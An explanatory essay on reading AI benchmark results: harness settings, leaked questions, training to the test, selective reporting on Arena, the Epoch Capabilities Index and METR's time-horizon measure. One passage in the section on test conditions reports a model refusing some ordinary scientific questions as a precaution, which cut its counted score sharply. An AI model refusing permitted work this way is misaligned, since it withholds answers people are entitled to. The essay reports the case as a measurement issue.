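Astra did better with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $23,500 compared with $26,100.

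OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

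OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness is fairer. OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use its products. ARC Prize wants a minimal setup that is the same for every company, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports both scores, but comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That makes the gain look like 92 points. On the Standard harness it was 55, which is still remarkable for two models a couple of months apart.

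Less visible changes in how a test is run can also affect scores. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit for each FrontierMath problem tenfold because models kept hitting it, but it reran only some recent models. Technical failures can lower a score too. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, 8 of the 48 attempts had connection errors, and Epoch generally marked such attempts as wrong.

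Refusals can have an even larger effect. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, declines some scientific questions as a precaution against misuse, and a weaker model can answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the weaker model's answers included. Counting refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

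Test conditions can bias the estimated pace in either direction. Progress looks too fast if new models get better harnesses and bigger budgets while older models keep their original scores, and too slow if a fixed harness lacks features that new models were trained to use.

### Check 4: training for the test and choosing what to report

A developer can train a model for a particular test, much as a school can drill pupils on past papers. Some of this training is harmless, since a model that practises competition mathematics does get better at mathematics. The score becomes misleading when it rises much more than the ability it is meant to measure.

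The best-known case concerns Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tried 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In the paper's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that their policy on testing before release was public.

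Reporting only the best of many versions' scores inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions and random error moves each rating by about 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. In the third week of November 2026, the seventh-place model had 1,503 points and the second-place model had 1,520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's weekly rankings. An extra 20 points would have moved the seventh-place model past the second-place one. New votes after release should shrink the error, provided the rating excludes the votes used to pick the winner.

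Companies also choose which benchmarks to include in their launch announcements. They do report some losses. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own table for Fable 5.2 shows Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on one automation test, 53.9% to 51.4%. But readers can't see the tests that a company ran and left out. This selection makes the best systems look more capable than they are, but it exaggerates the pace of improvement only if companies are selecting more aggressively than they used to.

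### Check 5: whether the test matches its name

A test meant to measure a quality such as reasoning can have secret questions, a perfect answer key and identical conditions for everyone, and still measure something else. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. The reviewers recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't clearly define it. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so for most of the rest a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is luck. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics test made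 from exams that ban calculators. Those exams use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle harder ones.

The rankings of November 2026 show how much a model's position depends on what the ranking measures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. It entered Arena's general ranking in seventh place, level on points with Anthropic's much older Claude Opus 4.6. The two rankings can differ without contradiction because Arena's votes record which answers people like.

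This fault is hard to quantify, but it probably makes progress look faster than it is. Benchmark authors prefer tasks whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks. Models are therefore likely to improve faster on what tests can measure than on the broader ability named in a benchmark's title.

### Evidence that gains survive

The strongest models generally don't do badly on new questions, so leaks and drilling probably don't explain most of the progress. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computation took days. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think scored 35 working in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Margondai and colleagues give this result extra weight because the problems were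 new and the score was officially certified.

FrontierMath offers a more direct test for leaks, because OpenAI paid for it and can see part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers tests on the original version, reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five from the withheld 20 and three from the 28 that OpenAI could see. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, though the numbers are small.

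The same reasoning works much better for GPT-6 Astra. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one. Epoch removed seven problems in the correction, so at least 13 of the withheld ones remain. Unless Epoch has shared them since, Astra solved at least 12 problems that its developer had never seen.

Newly written tests support the same conclusion. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026, has 206 professional tasks from 14 specialist suppliers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it poor at software engineering, and called Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement for Google. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) goes further by using 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, so there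 were no answers to leak. A proof-checking program verifies each solution.

Outside testers sometimes confirm companies' figures, too. Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. An outside test of Fable 5 gave 53%, with refusals on 9% of the questions. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable got about 58% of the rest right, very close to Anthropic's figure for Mythos. But OpenAI announced roughly 25% on FrontierMath for an early version of o3, and Epoch later measured about 10% for the released version. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

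### The checks applied to GPT-6 Astra

In its September 2026 announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. LLM Reference, a site that lists benchmark results, traces the FrontierMath score, 97.6% before rounding, to a run that Epoch started on 30 August, so OpenAI's figure and Epoch's should not count as separate confirmations.

| Check | FrontierMath Tier 4: 98% | ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% |
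|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions? | OpenAI could see many of the problems, but Astra also solved nearly all the withheld ones | ARC Prize does not publish the games it used |
| Wrong questions? | Epoch corrected the set in June 2026 | People can solve every game |
| Same conditions? | Comparable with other scores on the corrected set, but not with the 5% of July 2025 | Not comparable with scores on the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7% |
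| Selective reporting? | The best of several settings; one problem is worth 2.4 points | The best of six settings, but the worst was 96.7% |
| Does it match its name? | Research-level problems, but with answers that a program can check | Unfamiliar games with fixed rules; ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI |
| Gain that survives | From 88% (Fable 5, June) to 97.6%, or about four more problems | From 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 62.7% on the Standard harness |

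## Combining many tests into one index

A gain that passes all five checks is still a gain on one test, and one test covers only a short stretch of AI's progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 was a much better model. On WinoGrande, an older and easier test of common sense, o1 and o3 would probably both come close to full marks. Putting GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra on one scale therefore requires linking tests of very different difficulty, even though few models have taken both the easiest and the hardest ones.

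### Ability, difficulty and slope

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams, since 70% on an easy paper may show less ability than 50% on a hard one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* credits psychologists with the usual solution, item response theory. This method estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

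Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Their formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

*S* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = α(*C* − *D*)

Here *S* is the expected score from 0 to 1, *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and *e* is the constant 2.718. A model has the same *C* on every benchmark, and a benchmark has the same *D* and α for every model.

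The formula gives an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Much weaker models all score near zero and much stronger ones all score near 100%, so a benchmark distinguishes well between models only around the middle of its curve.

The slope determines how wide that middle is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on Epoch's scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI-1 has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI-1 is therefore better at separating two closely matched models, but it stops being useful sooner.

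Rearranging the formula gives

ln(*S* / (1 − *S*)) = α(*C* − *D*)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so the equation is the odds conversion from the section on individual tests, with difficulty and slope added.

### A toy case

Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, and three models. Only the middle model has taken both tests.

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not taken |
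| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | Not taken | 73% |

We can set Easy's difficulty at 0 and assume that both slopes are 1. Old scored 50% on Easy, so its ability equals Easy's difficulty, 0. Middle's odds on Easy are 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.3. The natural logarithm of that is about 2, so Middle's ability is 2. On Hard, Middle's odds are 0.12 / 0.88, whose logarithm is about −2, so Hard's difficulty is 2 units above Middle's ability, at 4. New's odds on Hard are 0.73 / 0.27, or 2.7. The logarithm of that is about 1, so New's ability is 1 unit above Hard's difficulty, at 5.

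New is therefore 5 units above Old, even though no test was given to both. The formula also predicts that New would score about 99% on Easy and Old about 2% on Hard, which anyone with access to the models could check.

The whole comparison depends on Middle. If some of Hard's questions had leaked into Middle's training data and raised its score there from 12% to 27%, Hard's estimated difficulty would be 3, and New's estimated ability would fall to 4 even though its score had not changed. The estimates also depend on the assumed slope. With a slope of 0.5 for Hard, the original scores put Hard's difficulty at 6 and New's ability at 8. Four scores are too few to determine the slope, because there are five unknowns: three abilities, plus Hard's difficulty and slope. A usable index needs many models that have taken overlapping sets of tests.

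### Fitting the real scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all the possible pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer. Their program started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted all the values together to minimise the sum, over all the known scores, of

(actual score − expected score)²

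A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where there is little data. The program did not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not force newer models to score higher.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the gaps between them, and so the expected scores, unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave the expected scores unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

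The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat, so a very hard test and an extremely hard one produce almost the same results. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult these tests are.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. By September 2026 it had 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models, according to Epoch's *Included benchmarks*.

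Before fitting the curves, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For example, it estimates that 40% of the problems in the original FrontierMath Tier 4 were faulty, so a raw score of 30% on that set counts as 50%. If a model has results at several levels of reasoning effort, Epoch uses the best result on each benchmark. The index therefore reflects what a model can do at its best settings, which are often its most expensive.

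Epoch now fits the curves with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model, and reports the average and a 90% interval. It then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those 20 points correspond to 0.84 units on the Rosetta Stone paper's scale, so the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

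Most of the scores below come from a single edition that Epoch AI published in late summer 2026. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra separately in September.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
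| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so Fable 5's one-point lead is far too small to establish which was better. ProPakistani nonetheless reported that Anthropic had "dethroned" OpenAI's model when Fable 5 took the lead in June.

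The yearly rate of progress depends heavily on which two models one compares:

| Start and end | Years | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 1.17 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 1.76 | 16.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.60 | 13.9 | 23 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.07 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 3.47 | 41 | 12 |

Someone could cite the first row to argue that AI was stagnating, or the third to argue that it was exploding. The first row starts at an unusually high point, because GPT-4 was about 13 points above the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later. Nearly a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4, and then only by 0.3 points. A comparison that starts with GPT-4 includes this slow period but not the jump before it. One that runs from GPT-4o to o1 leaves out most of the slow period and ends just after reasoning models brought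 another jump.

The first row is also the least certain. GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide, while the gain to GPT-4o is under three.

A line fitted through all the record-setting models depends less on any one of them. Epoch AI's lines rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and by 6 points a year for other models. Researchers have to compare different curves over the whole series to find out whether the trend changed. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) concludes that it did.

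### How to read a point

A one-point rise in a model's ECI multiplies its expected odds on a benchmark by a fixed factor that depends on the benchmark's slope, so the same gain in ECI helps more on some benchmarks than on others. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI-1. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI-1.

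Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, which makes it reasonable to compare gains. The frontier gained about 70% as many points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra as it had from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in 13 months instead of 29. But this comparison depends on the logistic curve. A different curve could rank the models in the same order while stretching the top of the scale and squeezing the bottom, which would change the relative sizes of the gains. The order is more secure than the sizes of the gains, at least for models whose intervals don't overlap.

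Ratios of scores are meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but on the Rosetta Stone paper's scale the same two models have abilities of 2.65 and 1.81, a difference of 46%. If Epoch had set its reference points at 10 and 30 instead of 130 and 150, GPT-5 would appear three times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. GPT-6 Astra's 167 is 32% higher than GPT-4's 126.2, but it is meaningless to say that AI became 32% more capable between the two.

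When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. But Epoch's list of 59 benchmarks now includes METR's results, so the two measures are not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A top score on the index also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

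### One number for many abilities

The formula describes each model's ability with a single number, so it cannot represent a model that is excellent at programming but poor at interpreting pictures. Ho and colleagues accept that this assumption is false. They chose it for simplicity and defend it by showing that the formula predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, meaning the formula accounted for about four-fifths of the variation between models. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it was 0.71.

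The errors in these predictions differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, but its other results are weaker.

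Because the index gives each model a single score, that score depends heavily on the mix of tests. Epoch counts at most one version of each FrontierMath set per model, so no more than 57 of the 59 benchmarks can apply to any one model. Judging by their names and descriptions, six of these 57 test mathematics and at least eight test programming, which together make up about a quarter of the total. The share is higher among the tests that can still separate the newest models. Fourteen of the benchmarks use scores reported by developers, and most of these are old tests, such as SuperGLUE and MMLU, on which every leading model now does well. Without the developer-reported benchmarks, mathematics and programming make up about 30%.

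That is enough to matter, because developers have worked especially hard on these two subjects, where a program can check the answers. Suppose all tests carried equal weight, and models improved by the equivalent of 20 index points on 30% of them and not at all on the rest. The index would rise by about 6 points, and the single score would not show that most abilities had failed to improve. Such uneven progress in a year is unlikely, and whether one general ability explains most scores is an empirical question. Still, someone who cares about translation or medical advice should look at tests of those things before relying on the ECI.

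The way test makers divide up their questions also affects the result. The method uses one overall score per benchmark, so MMLU's many thousands of questions enter as a single number, as do FrontierMath Tier 4's few dozen. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight without adding information. Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions instead, as item response theory normally does, but for many benchmarks nobody has published them.

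### Scores that change after the test

Each time Epoch adds models or benchmarks, it fits all the curves again, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Just after Fable 5's release in June 2026, Epoch gave it 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160. By late summer the scores were 162.5 and 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.06. The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 never change, because Epoch fixes them and measures everything else relative to them.

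These shifts are small compared with the 41-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, but they can distort a rate calculated over a few months. The frontier appears to have risen 6 points in 86 days, from Fable 5's June score of 161 to Astra's 167, which is a rate of about 25 points a year. With Fable 5's revised score, the rate falls to about 19 points a year.

Mixing editions can also affect longer comparisons. GPT-4's score was 125.8 in an earlier edition, not 126.2. Combining that older score with the newer ones for GPT-4o and o1 changes the first two rates in the table above from 2.2 and 9.3 points a year to 2.6 and 9.6. The difference is slight, but it comes entirely from Epoch's recalculation. Where possible, it is better to calculate a trend from scores in a single edition.

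Scores from different versions of the index can be even harder to compare. Anthropic has built its own version with many internal benchmarks. The reference page *Epoch AI* notes that this version's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### An index without a fixed scale

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler index that averages a model's scores on a current selection of tests. The average depends on which tests are selected, which is a weakness over long periods. Suppose a model scores 90%, 60% and 30% on three tests, for an average of 60%. If the testing firm retires the first test because it is too easy, and the model scores 15% on its replacement, the average drops to 35% although the model hasn't changed. The firm therefore has to run older models on the new selection before anyone can compare them with newer ones. The ECI can adjust for such a replacement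 because it estimates each test's difficulty.

Artificial Analysis often changes which tests its index includes. It moved to version 4.3 in September 2026 and scored GPT-6 Astra at 53. Later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave the model 57. The most likely reason is another revision of the index, though a difference in settings could also explain the change. Plotting both scores on one graph would show a four-point improvement in a model that may not have changed.

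Comparing models within one version of an index is much safer than comparing them across versions. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also about six points above Sol on the ECI, but the similar gaps are a coincidence, because points on the two indexes have no fixed relation to each other.

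## Measuring progress by the length of tasks completed

METR, the evaluation group, measures what a model can do by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. Working time is a more familiar unit than points on the ECI, where the frontier's rise from 150 to 167 doesn't show what the newer model can do. If a model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its 50% *time horizon* is one hour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the frontier's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

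The time a person needs for a task is used here only to measure the task's difficulty. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that METR (2026) corrected in a January note on the measure's limits. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Many short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

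### How METR measures a horizon

METR first chooses the tasks. The original suite had 170, in three groups. Sixty-six were single steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 were software tasks lasting from 1 minute to 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a skilled person 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. The other seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program marks every task.

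METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

Next the model attempts each task several times, with tools supplied by a harness. METR used about eight attempts per task for the paper and now uses six. Each attempt either passes or fails. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark is roughly the score a competent person achieves.

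Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = β(ln *h* − ln *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope of the curve. A program finds the values of *h* and β that best match the passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, *x* is zero and *p* is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

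METR uses the same formula as the ECI, but with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR sets it in advance by timing people on the tasks. Because time has a natural zero, it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice as long as another, although tasks that take twice as long may not be twice as hard.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

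On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points determine the slope. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

ln 4 = β × ln(289 / 27)

which is 1.39 = 2.37β, and β is about 0.58.

The curve then predicts success at any other length. An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, so

*x* = 0.58 × ln(289 / 480) = −0.30

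and *p* is about 43%. That is not much below 50%, although the task is two-thirds longer than the horizon. The curve is shallow, and it predicts a 22% success rate even on 40-hour tasks, of which the suite had none.

When the curve of success rate against task length is shallow, small changes in success rate produce large changes in the horizon. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 60% rather than 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, and the rest of the curve had shifted to match, its horizon would have doubled.

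### From two seconds to sixteen hours

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
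| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first three rows come from the original suite. Most of the others come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. The values for o1 and Opus 4.6 are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and those for Mythos Preview are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

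The horizon grew at least 28,800-fold from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview, or nearly 15 doublings in a little over seven years. The first section discussed the claim that GPT-3 fails most five-minute programming tasks while a model of late 2026 completes at least half of those that take a full working day. In the table, GPT-3's horizon is 9 seconds, well short of five minutes. Mythos Preview's whole interval is above eight hours, so a model earlier than the one in the claim could probably already complete at least half of the day-long tasks.

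### Working out a doubling time

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on the newer suite, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That 5.3-fold increase equals log₂(320 / 60), or 2.42, doublings, which gives a doubling time of 273 / 2.42, or about 113 days.

Two points are weak evidence of a trend. If Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval and Opus's was at the bottom, the doubling time was about 400 days. In the opposite case, it was about 60 days. The estimate also depends on the starting model. OpenAI's o3 came out seven weeks after Sonnet with a horizon twice as long, and starting from o3 instead lengthens the doubling time to 158 days.

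METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of all the record-setting models. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. METR's later figures depend on the period and on the suite:

| Period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
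| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day doubling time includes old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The shorter doubling times for later periods suggest that progress sped up, though whether it did depends on more than this one measure.

Comparing the two columns shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two columns don't measure quite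 the same thing. The new harness METR adopted at the same time had a smaller effect overall, although on the original tasks it raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered the estimate for o3 from 94 to 78.

### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' time horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could train a model on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. Passing one or two more of the 14 tasks raises the success rate in that range by about ten percentage points. On a curve like Opus 4.5's, that can double the estimated time horizon, unless results on shorter or longer tasks keep the curve from shifting.

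Replying to a similar complaint under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors wrote that a time horizon is easy to interpret but needs a lot of data, and that the team made the fewest tasks that gave acceptable error bars. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 has since raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

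METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as already nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why its interval extends to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has insisted that people take the noise in these estimates seriously. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

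*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet was plainly the better model. The objection is weaker than it looks because, as Kwa and colleagues explain, the errors are highly correlated between models. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so it can be clear which of two models is better even when neither horizon is known precisely. For the same reason, METR is more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon.

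### Whose working time?

The people METR timed were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them an exceedingly small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

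Familiarity with the work seems to affect how long a task takes even more than skill does. On a few of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR accepts that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert needs in an ordinary job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, which is sensible but much less impressive than "two hours of professional work".

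METR averaged only the successful attempts, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. In the paper, people attempted the longer tasks 558 times and succeeded 286 times. Someone who gave up after six hours might have needed ten, so leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

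Errors in the human times need not affect the estimated pace, since an error that multiplies every time equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. In every variation of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length would change it more. Suppose the times are right for tasks of a few minutes but twice too long for tasks of several hours. Opus 4.5's horizon would then be 160 minutes, and the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would be about 179 days instead of 151. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such bias, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to test it.

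### Clean tasks and automatic marking

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program checks whether the result is right. Witkin lists other ways they are easier than real work, all of which METR acknowledges in its paper: they involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a mistake has severe consequences in very few.

Kwa and colleagues examined how much this matters by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half. This is useful evidence about the pace, though even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. METR has since found that performance drops substantially when people judge the agents'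 work as a whole.

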